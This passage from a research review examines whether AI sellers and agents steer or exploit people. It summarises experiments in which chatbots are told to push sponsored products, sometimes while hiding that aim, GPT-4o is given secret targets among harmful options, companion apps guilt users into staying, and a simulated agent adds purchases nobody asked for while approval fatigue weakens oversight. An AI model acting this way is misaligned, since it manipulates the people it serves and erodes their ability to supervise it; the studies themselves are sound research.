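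More simply, a regulator with the power to order an experiment could have the platform give a random group of users the same number of rewards at random times. If their choices differed from everyone else's, the timing was steering people. The regulator wouldn't need a theory of how the steering happened, but would still have to find out whether it left people worse off.

### The same tasks with language models

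If people delegate their choices to AI agents, an adversary could study the agents instead of the people. Zhang and colleagues applied Dezfouli and colleagues' method to four language models, training a separate adversary for each. They presented the two-option task as a story about a space explorer choosing which of two planets to search for gold.

| Player | Target choices without an adversary | Target choices with an adversary |
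|---|---|---|
| People | About 50% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

Three of the models were much easier to steer than people. Once a planet had given a reward, they kept returning to it and hardly reacted when it later gave none, so the adversary could use up the other planet's rewards at little risk. GPT-3.5 explored more, as people do, and was about as hard to steer as people were.

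In the trust game, GPT-3.5 did worst. It kept investing despite poor repayments, and the selfish adversary earned 377 units from it, about 100 more than from people. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 invested so little that the adversary finished with less than they did. The habit that protected GPT-3.5 in the other task didn't help it here, so a single score for exploitability would be misleading. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the method needs only a record of an agent's choices, and a seller can produce as many records as it likes by running the agent itself.

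### From one-cent rewards to real purchases

People in the two-option task received 40 cents for taking part and typically won about 25 cents more. With so little at stake, sticking with a square that seemed to work was a sensible way to save effort. People might explore more when choosing a pension, but they rarely make that choice and so have few chances to learn from the results.

The adversary also had far more control than a seller. It decided every reward, and people had no other source of information. A shopper can read reviews, ask a friend or go to another shop, and a seller can't decide from one day to the next whether a coffee machine will work. Sellers do control the timing of discounts, loyalty points, free delivery and prizes in games, so the method seems most likely to work with those.

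Getting suitable training data is another obstacle. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversaries on data from people doing the same task they used in the later tests. They warn that the network's forecasts may become unreliable when an adversary pushes people into situations that were rare in the original data. A shop may face this problem too, because its products and prices change and its rivals respond.

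Other attempts to influence people have shrunk outside the laboratory. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite an analysis of many nudge studies which found that, after correction for the tendency to publish only successes, the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. The effect of RaCaS was 1.16. They regard their result as a lower bound, because they chose many details of the program arbitrarily and could improve them. That may be true of the task itself, but it is a weak basis for predicting what would happen in a shop. (An agent that talks to people has other ways to steer them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this on 233 people, though also with hypothetical choices.)

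A useful and easy next step would be to rerun the two-option task with 20 rewards on the target and 30 on the other square, then with 15 and 35, to see how few rewards the target can have before people stop choosing it. If the adversary could still get people to choose the target 70% of the time with half as many rewards there as on the other square, it would be causing them a clear loss as well as steering them.

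The field version could use discounts in a grocery app. Every customer would get the same number of discounts, of the same value, over six months. One group would get them at random times, a second on a schedule designed by experienced marketers, a third on a fixed schedule optimised with a model, and a fourth from an adversary that adapts to each customer. The target might be the shop's own brand of coffee, which would at first cost the same as an equally good rival and later cost $1 more. Customers would agree to take part in a study of discounts, and the researchers would refund any losses at the end.

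The first stage would measure steering, and the second would measure what people lose by being steered. The researchers would need about 10,000 customers in each group to detect a difference of two percentage points in a single choice between two brands, but fewer if customers made repeated purchases. They should also track what customers buy elsewhere, since someone who gets tired of the app's coffee can go to another shop, an option that people in the laboratory didn't have.

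## Whether AI sellers steer buyers more than people and older interfaces do

Unlike the software that steered people between two squares, an AI agent in a shop can talk to buyers. It can describe the goods, answer objections and leave out information. Several experiments since 2025 have measured how much this changes people's choices, with results ranging from no effect to almost tripling the share who pick a promoted product. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the experiments compare the AI with.

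### Against a search page

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models (DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5). In all five versions of the experiment, software picked a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored. Two versions put those books first. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers to choose a sponsored book.

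| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

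The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were promoted. Readers who noticed no promotion scored zero. The last column is based on a choice between the book and $1, which readers made once before and once after the researchers told them which books had sponsors.

Picking at random would give 20%. The persuading chatbot was about 41 points above that, 39 above the search page, and 34 above a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. Moving from a search page to a chat added four points, which could be random variation, so the instruction to persuade mattered far more than the chat format. The five models did not differ significantly in how well they followed that instruction.

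It isn't clear that the conversation itself caused the effect, though. The persuading chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It was also much more likely to attach warnings or caveats to books without a sponsor, and often described them flatly. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had talked down the alternatives. It praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, so the researchers could learn little about what praise added. Salvi and colleagues warn that these are only associations, since the chatbot picked its tactics in response to each reader. A printed catalogue with the same slanted blurbs might have had part of the effect, but no group was shown one.

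The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points. With about 400 people in each group, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to around 12 points. Labels may therefore help, but a majority of readers who saw them still chose sponsored books. One likely reason is that a label identifies the book the chatbot is pushing but not the books it has played down.

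The chatbot that concealed its aim lost about 20 of the 34 points that open persuasion had gained over mere placement, but fewer readers noticed any bias (15% compared with 22%). At least with these models, a seller who wants to stay unnoticed has to give up some sales, but it can still sell far more than a search page does.

### Whether the readers lost anything

Between 30% and 39% of readers in each group kept their book when first offered the dollar, and the differences between groups were not significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people. Since the people it steered valued their books as much, on this measure, as people who had used the search page, the result is good evidence that the chatbot steered readers but poor evidence that it exploited them.

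The dollar test could easily miss a loss, however. Suppose the chatbot talks a reader into a book worth $2 to her instead of one worth $5. She has lost $3, but she will still keep the $2 book if offered $1 for it. The design also kept losses small, because the chatbot's sponsored books were picked at random from the five that best matched the reader's request, whereas a shop would promote whatever earned it the most.

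The second offer comes closer to measuring regret. If 35 readers in 100 kept the book at first and 30 kept it after learning about the sponsorship, one in seven of the keepers changed their minds. Only part of that is due to persuasion, since the share who kept their book also fell by three percentage points with the chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first. Readers could also swap their book only for a dollar, not for the book they would have picked without the sales talk.

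Most people who use a general chatbot are in a different position from these readers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' public documents as of May 2026 and found that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot showed labelled ads separately, below the answer. Anthropic had promised to keep ads out of Claude. Qiu and Mei found no major system that openly sold influence over the wording of its replies, although researchers have designed auctions to sell such influence. They also cite earlier experiments, including one by Tang and co-authors, in which people often failed to notice ads written into a chatbot's replies and sometimes found those replies as helpful as ones without ads, or more helpful.

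General assistants also seem slow to push for a sale unless told to. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched 56 older conversations in which people said they wanted to buy something. The first reply contained a recommendation in 24 of them, but it never urged a step such as adding the item to a basket or booking a demonstration. GPT-5.4 used such phrases in about 10% of its answers to requests to buy or book, and in none of its answers to requests for a recommendation. Counting phrases is crude and would miss a subtle pitch, but the finding fits the e-book result, in which chatbots without a sales instruction described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same language.

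A shop's own assistant is different, because selling is its job.

### Against an assistant with nothing to sell

The study by Sabour and colleagues included wrong answers, which the e-book experiment did not, so it provides better evidence about harm, although its choices were hypothetical.

In the part of the experiment about money, 116 people advised an imaginary customer who wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop. In each case, one of four options suited the customer's needs and budget. The others were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was too elaborate and expensive, and one with a low initial price and a subscription that would eventually exceed the budget. People rated the options, talked to GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

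One version of GPT-4o was a neutral assistant. Another had a secret target among the bad options and a scoring rule that gave it 100 points if the person moved to the target, 50 for another bad option and nothing for the good one. A third had the same target and a list of manipulative tactics from the psychological literature.

| | Neutral | Secret target | Secret target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
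| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Stayed with the best option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Stayed with a harmful option | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |

(These figures come from the detailed results. The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two numbers in the top row, which the paper's own tables don't support.)

The middle two rows add up to the share of cases that ended with the best option, which was about 48% after a neutral conversation and about 15% after a manipulative one. That is a large difference, even with only 38 to 40 people in each group. But about half the cases ended without the best option even with the neutral assistant, so either the problems were hard or the neutral advice was poor.

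Adding a list of tactics to GPT-4o's objective made no detectable difference to how many people switched to a harmful option. Given only the objective, GPT-4o came up with its own tactics. A shop therefore wouldn't need expertise in psychology to set up a manipulative assistant, and might not realise it had done so if it wrote only a sales target.

Few people suspected the assistant. Of those who talked to the version with only a secret target, 87% called it helpful and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Among those who talked to the version that also used the tactics, 29% mentioned such signs. The tactics may have made the assistant slightly easier to detect without making it more effective, but the groups were too small to establish this.

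The experiment can't show how people would behave with their own money. Participants were choosing unbranded products for somebody else, from short descriptions, with nothing at stake. Many of them might have looked up the supplier before paying for a tracker available only by pre-order.

### Against one-sided information cards

A neutral assistant and a manipulative one have different aims. To compare media with the same aim, researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). A third of the participants turned over cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which also argued for one side. In one version, the model had a hidden goal and orders not to deceive anyone. In the other, the researchers also told it to use manipulative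 tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

The studies covered investment funds, dietary supplements and public policy. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. The rows on changed preferences include only people who initially leaned the other way.

| | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed which fund they preferred | 35% | 62% | 65% |
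| Invested some of a $1 bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Changed which supplement they preferred | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The AI clearly did better than the cards with investments. With supplements, the version with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards at changing minds. Among people who already leaned its way, half moved much further in that direction, compared with 58% of those who read the cards. Neither version persuaded significantly more people to spend money on a supplement, and the small differences in donations could also be due to chance.

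Akbulut and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between funds and supplements. Gemini's safety training may have made it stiff on health topics. People rated it as less knowledgeable about health than about investments (2.8 against 4.1 out of 5 with only a hidden goal) and more repetitive. The AI may also look weaker on health partly because the supplement cards it was compared with were more persuasive. They looked like reviews from a focus group, which people may trust more than the opinions of financial analysts.

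Some of the change in investment choices may have come from people understanding the funds better, because a conversation of at least five exchanges gave them more time with an unfamiliar subject than a few cards did. Choosing either fund wasn't a mistake in itself, since one was steady and the other risky. The bonus went into whatever mix of funds the person had settled on, so it measured confidence more than obedience. The study found that the AI could steer investment choices, but for ethical reasons it was not designed to cause real losses.

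Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons pool the AI and card groups, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country agree to donate or sign up for things, however they are asked.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

For a company testing a model before release, counting how often the model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) is much easier than measuring how many people it sways (its efficacy). Counting would be enough if models that used these tactics more often also swayed more people.

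When researchers asked Gemini to manipulate people in conversations about policy, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% when they didn't ask. Yet the two versions changed people's minds at about the same rate. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to change fewer minds, while those that cast doubt on other sources of information or blamed a group of outsiders tended to change more.

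Part of the explanation may be that most of the persuasion comes from ordinary argument. Akbulut and colleagues cite the large political persuasion experiments described earlier, which found that much of a model's persuasiveness depended on how many facts it supplied. If the facts have already persuaded everyone who is open to persuasion, appealing to guilt adds little and may annoy people. The model could also be turning to fear or guilt only after it meets resistance, which would make those tactics look useless even if they help.

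Measurement error will also have obscured any real link between tactics and results. Another AI model counted the tactics, and it agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples but with lay raters on only 57% of a deliberately difficult set.

The version ordered to manipulate did, however, change more minds about supplements (55% against 41%) and more often strengthen people's existing preference for a fund. The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the extra tactics caused those differences. For now, a low count of manipulative phrases is weak evidence that a sales assistant is harmless. King (2026) adds in DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

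### Against a shop with no assistant

Evidence from real shops is more realistic, but most of it comes from sellers. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial by the maker of Javo, an AI sales agent. Between May and September 2026, the company randomly gave 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites either no assistant, Javo, or an agent that ran on GPT-5.2 with the same interface and instructions. (Some sites also had human staff.) Javo raised revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, by 10% compared with no assistant, with a plausible range from 5% to 15%. Tannenbaum also cites experiments by Fang and co-authors on a large retail platform, where an AI chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3% without worsening returns or ratings.

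An AI agent can raise revenue without talking people into anything. For example, a shopper may leave a furniture site because she can't find out whether a sofa will fit through her door. If a chatbot answers correctly and she buys the sofa, both she and the shop benefit. These trials can't separate such sales from ones that customers would reverse if they knew more.

The comparison between the two agents is more informative. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo turned 21.6% more into customers than the GPT-5.2 agent did. Javo is built on Qwen3-32B, an open model, so its advantage presumably comes from its training. Its makers first trained it on millions of commercial conversations. They then used 190,000 pairs of replies to teach it to prefer those that came before a purchase, booking or other progress over those that came before the customer stalled or left.

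Like the software that settled on the month-long free trial, this training favours whatever sells, whether a reply informs people or confuses them. The company tried to prevent this with 34,000 examples that taught Javo not to invent discounts or make claims that weren't in the catalogue. It reports that returns, complaints and unsupported claims stayed within limits set in advance. Those checks are useful against lying, but they would miss a customer who is happy with a $900 laptop because nobody mentioned that the $600 one would do.

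### Against human sellers

The comparison that matters most to the argument over a new kind of harm is with people, and here AI's record is mixed.

*Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 paper by Luo and co-authors, describes a field experiment in which chatbots or human workers made structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, offering a loan renewal. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, customers were more than 79.7% less likely to buy. They were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less caring, although the software was the same.

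That is a far bigger effect than the "sponsored" labels had on readers of e-books, who already knew they were talking to a machine and had chosen to. The labels told them that a product had a sponsor. The telephone customers hadn't asked for a call, and learning that the caller was a machine gave them an easy reason to hang up. The effect was smaller for customers who had used AI before, so it may have shrunk as more people have used it.

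AI did clearly worse than people at getting borrowers to pay what they owed. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese lender that used both human and AI debt collectors. Each month the lender took a random tenth of the larger overdue debts owed by borrowers who had been late once before and split them in two. Human callers handled one half throughout, while AI handled calls for the other half until the fifth day after the due date, and then people took over.

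By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected less than human callers, by an amount equal to 12% of the money overdue. People then closed most of that gap within a few weeks, but about 0.8 percentage points remained after a month and had hardly shrunk a year later. Borrowers the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 payments.

The lender gave nearly all debts below a cut-off of 300 yuan (about $42) to AI permanently, and gave those just above it to people by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts on either side of the cut-off and found that AI was nine points behind people after a month and about five after a year. In the long run, AI was furthest behind with borrowers who had poor credit scores. These borrowers probably found it hardest to pay, so a reminder would have had less effect on them and persuasion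 more.

Promises may explain part of this. In the first call that a borrower answered, the rate of promises to pay was 21 percentage points lower for AI callers, and borrowers broke more of the promises they made to a machine. People may feel that they owe a machine nothing, or that breaking a promise to one is less embarrassing.

The result matters for selling because most of the AI successes above involved choices with little at stake, such as picking a sponsored book over another free one. Getting people to part with money they would rather keep is harder, and a human voice seems to help. Persuading borrowers to repay a debt isn't exploitation, though, and may well save them late fees. The lender's software was also primitive. It dated from 2018, sorted whatever borrowers said into seven categories, and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. A current voice model would presumably converse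 better, but if borrowers feel less bound by promises to machines, a better voice would solve that problem only if they didn't realize they were talking to one.

Contrary to the lower-cost view, human callers were also the better investment, even after deducting wages. The exception was small debts, where human and AI callers came out even, which fits the break-even rule.

### Live chat in 2026

The Javo trial is the most recent comparison with human sellers. On 20 websites where staff already answered customers' messages, Tannenbaum reports that 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy or book, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. The trial ruled out a Javo rate more than 7% below the human rate and found no significant advantage for Javo. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with a person.

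Javo told visitors that it was an AI, and the penalty for disclosure seemed to disappear, but the comparison has flaws. Visitors were randomly assigned a chat window but could choose whether to use it. People who dislike talking to machines could ignore Javo and so be left out of the figures, whereas in 2019 the machine called them. The windows also differed. Javo greeted visitors after 25 seconds on a product page, while the human staff used each site's ordinary chat box. Either difference could have changed who took part, though it is hard to say in which direction. Comparing everyone assigned to each window would avoid this problem. The author also works for the company that sells Javo, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the trial.

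Tannenbaum describes SalesLLM, a benchmark with simulated customers on which the best of 15 models matched junior to intermediate Chinese salespeople but not experts. However, the scores depend heavily on which simulated customer is used. In the English version, the models' scores with one simulated customer had a correlation of only 0.24 with their scores with another.

AI has done better at changing opinions. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that earlier studies found AI messages as persuasive as those of typical human writers, and sometimes more so. In one of these studies, by Bai and co-authors, AI and human messages shifted views on policy by similar amounts, but readers credited the AI messages with facts and logic and the human messages with originality. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies that compared models with more skilled or motivated persuaders than typical writers. In one,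 by Schoenegger and co-authors, models were more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade, and in other work they were more persuasive than political consultants. These results agree with the debate study described earlier and with the phishing trials, in which software had caught up with experts by 2024.

People can change an opinion without spending money, and buyers are wary of sellers. Tannenbaum cites an experiment by Farmer and Harding (2026) in which obvious signs of a profit motive could lower what people would pay for a product recommended by an AI, relative to one recommended by a human. A shop's chatbot may therefore lose some of the trust that makes a general assistant persuasive.

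### A contest over phone bills

AI told to sell has steered buyers far more than a search page or a neutral assistant did. It also steered them more than one-sided cards did when the product was an investment, but only about as much when it was a supplement. Compared with people, AI has done as well as competent sellers in two settings and better than beginners, but worse when it disclosed that it was an AI on an unexpected call or asked for an overdue payment. None of the comparisons with human sellers measured what the buyer lost, so they can't show that AI exploits people more than a salesperson does.

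Newer models may sell better than the ones in these studies. Sabour and colleagues used GPT-4o, from 2024, and the e-book and DeepMind experiments used models from around the end of 2025. But five quite different models steered readers about equally well, and Javo, which was specially trained, outsold GPT-5.2. Both results suggest that instructions and sales training matter at least as much as general ability, so a shop may not need the latest model.

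Mobile phone plans would suit a decisive trial because the cost of a buyer's mistake is unusually easy to calculate. Researchers could recruit people who are about to change plans and have a year of bills to show. One group would get a plain comparison table. A second would talk to an AI told to find the best plan for the customer, and a third to an AI told to earn as much as possible for the phone company. A fourth would text with experienced salespeople on commission, who would have the same information about each customer as the AI. At the start, researchers would tell half of the customers in the last two groups whether they were dealing with a person or a machine.

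Six months later, the researchers would compare what each customer had paid with the cost of the cheapest plan that would have covered her use, and refund the difference. If these losses vary by about $15 a month from one customer to the next, detecting a $2 difference between two groups would take roughly 900 people in each. The human group would need somewhat more, because some salespeople are much better than others and the trial would need several dozen of them. That would be affordable. Nine hundred 15-minute chats would take 225 hours and cost $7,200 at the $32 an hour that Tannenbaum paid sellers in his benchmark tests, plus commission.

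Some customers would not mind paying extra for data they never used, because they like having it in reserve. The researchers should therefore show each customer her bills and the cheaper plan, and ask whether she would choose her plan again. They should also record who returns to the same seller. E-book readers thought less of their choice after learning that a chatbot had steered them, but their opinion barely fell when a search page had done so. If phone customers react the same way when their bills arrive, an AI seller that makes a first sale could lose the customer's next one.

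## Whether AI agents take more of people's attention than earlier tools

Firms can make money from people's attention by showing them advertisements or keeping them subscribed. The definition of exploitation used for purchases also applies to attention. A service exploits someone if it profits by keeping her for an hour that, on reflection, she would rather have spent asleep. Firms can also profit from inattention, as when people keep paying for subscriptions they have forgotten.

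AI agents could both hold people's attention and require it. A chatbot that offers company can make it hard for people to end a conversation. When an agent books, buys and deletes things for people, they need to watch for actions they didn't ask for.

### How a longer visit can be worth less

Online platforms usually infer what people want from what they do, so they treat a longer visit as a better one. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even if a platform's owners only want to make users happy. It compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

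In their model, a user watches a series of videos and has two sets of preferences. Her impulses respond only to the video in front of her. Her reflective side looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as what she really wants. Four numbers describe a visit:

- *v* is the value of each video to her while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could otherwise do in that time.
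- *q* is the chance, after each video, that she is still interested in more.
- *p* is the chance that a video makes her watch another on impulse, whether or not she is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While she is interested, she gains *v* − *W* from each video, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. After that she wants to leave, but can do so only when a video fails to trigger the impulse. She therefore watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average and loses *W* on each:

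average length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a video is worth 2 to her while she is interested, and the alternative is worth 1.

| Videos | *q* | *p* | Average number watched | Net value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
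| Much harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |

She watches 20 videos in both the second row and the last, so a platform that measures only viewing can't tell them apart. But in the last row, she watches ten of them after she has had enough, which cancels out what she gained from the first ten. If *p* rises any further, she stops visiting, so the model can explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

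Moreish videos may also be better videos, so they aren't always bad for her. If each video is worth 2 + *p*, she does best when *p* is about 0.68, watching about 12 videos for a net value of nearly 15. A platform that maximised viewing would raise *p* to about 0.95, and she would watch about 30 videos for no net value.

The user in the model is sophisticated and never makes a visit that she expects to regret. A naive user who thought she would leave after ten ordinary videos would still visit if *p* were 0.95. She would watch another 19 on average and end up 9 worse off than if she had stayed away.

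### What engagement-ranked feeds show people

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this gap between behaviour and preferences on Twitter, which ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them. They collected the first ten tweets in each of 806 users' ranked feeds and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked users which kinds of tweet they wanted to see.

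Users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets in the chronological feed, and for political tweets, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets also expressed much more anger. Ranking gave people little more of what they said they wanted, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that it made them spend more time on the site.

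Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, so this does not mean that feeds mostly show people things they dislike. What people say they want also may not be best for them. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed was less angry but also contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

The way a feed is ranked has a large effect on how much time people spend on it. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that when Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that news feeds young adults arranged themselves were less like an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds were. AI agents should therefore be compared with tools that were already good at holding people's attention.

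### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, extra features or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these chatbots respond when someone says goodbye. In three collections of real conversations, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer ones.

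The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, where it exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. The share of replies that used guilt, fear of missing out or similar pressure was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, had none. The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31%.

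These figures don't show that anyone designed the replies to keep people talking. Users create many of the characters on some of these apps, and a clingy reply may suit the character. But an app's owner can choose whether to leave such replies in, and Flourish shows that an app can work without them.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies to the goodbye and was free to leave. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

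| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages | Readers' intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest and didn't make readers more eager to quit, although they found it more manipulative than the neutral reply. Mild dark patterns had a similar advantage over aggressive ones. Nobody asked the people who stayed whether they later resented it, so the last column is only a rough substitute for that answer.

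In a follow-up with another 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, but expected enjoyment remained at about 57. People seem to have stayed in the chat without expecting to enjoy it more, like the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model once she has had enough. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

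The effect was small in absolute terms, at most 82 extra seconds on a single occasion. "One more thing" is also close to a direct request for a reply, and it may stop working once users learn that what follows is never very interesting.

### A month of conversation with a friendly chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied people over a longer period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made versions of a Llama model that were warmer or colder than usual, and 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

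At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who talked to the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. The researchers found no benefit to their psychological or social health.

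Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and in this trial participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. A company that chose its chatbot's style from first impressions would therefore overestimate how much users would like it a month later. But very warm versions were less appealing than moderately warm ones, so a company can't keep increasing people's attachment by making its chatbot more affectionate. Because participants had agreed to a fixed schedule, the trial can't show whether warmth would have led them to spend more time with the chatbot.

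### When people only have to approve

Other agents are useful because they need little attention. Developers often have an agent ask permission before it acts so that people stay in control, but this works only if people read the requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

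Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, which could explain why so few refused but doesn't easily explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

The requests may also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that work with people's files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files.

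In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions over a day. Nobody had asked for seven of these actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

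Another group first set rules for the agent on reading private information, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 81% of them. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the actions they hadn't requested.

That could mean that cautious people chose "never" and so had fewer requests to refuse. But even counting everything the rules blocked, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had dealt with the risk. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, though, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules.

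Some people may have wanted the insurance, and none of the money was real. Still, insurance and lounge passes are the sort of extras a travel company would like an agent to add. Suppose an agent asks for 50 approvals a week and each takes 30 seconds to check properly. Checking them all takes 25 minutes, which costs $10 to someone who values her time at $24 an hour. If she expects unwanted extras to cost less than $10 a week, it makes sense for her not to check, and a company that knows this can add $9 of them every week.

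Developers could make the problem worse by building agents that use past approvals to decide what they may do without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust, so such an agent could stop asking users who don't trust it any more than before.

### Accepting an agent's answer

People can also be inattentive when they ask for advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot they could consult. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. People's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People accepted its wrong answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's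 *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback made them override the chatbot more often, but didn't solve the problem. The Next Web describes a later experiment in which people using a chatbot that was usually wrong got 9% of answers right, compared with 27% for people without AI. Paying for accuracy raised the chatbot users' score only to 16%.

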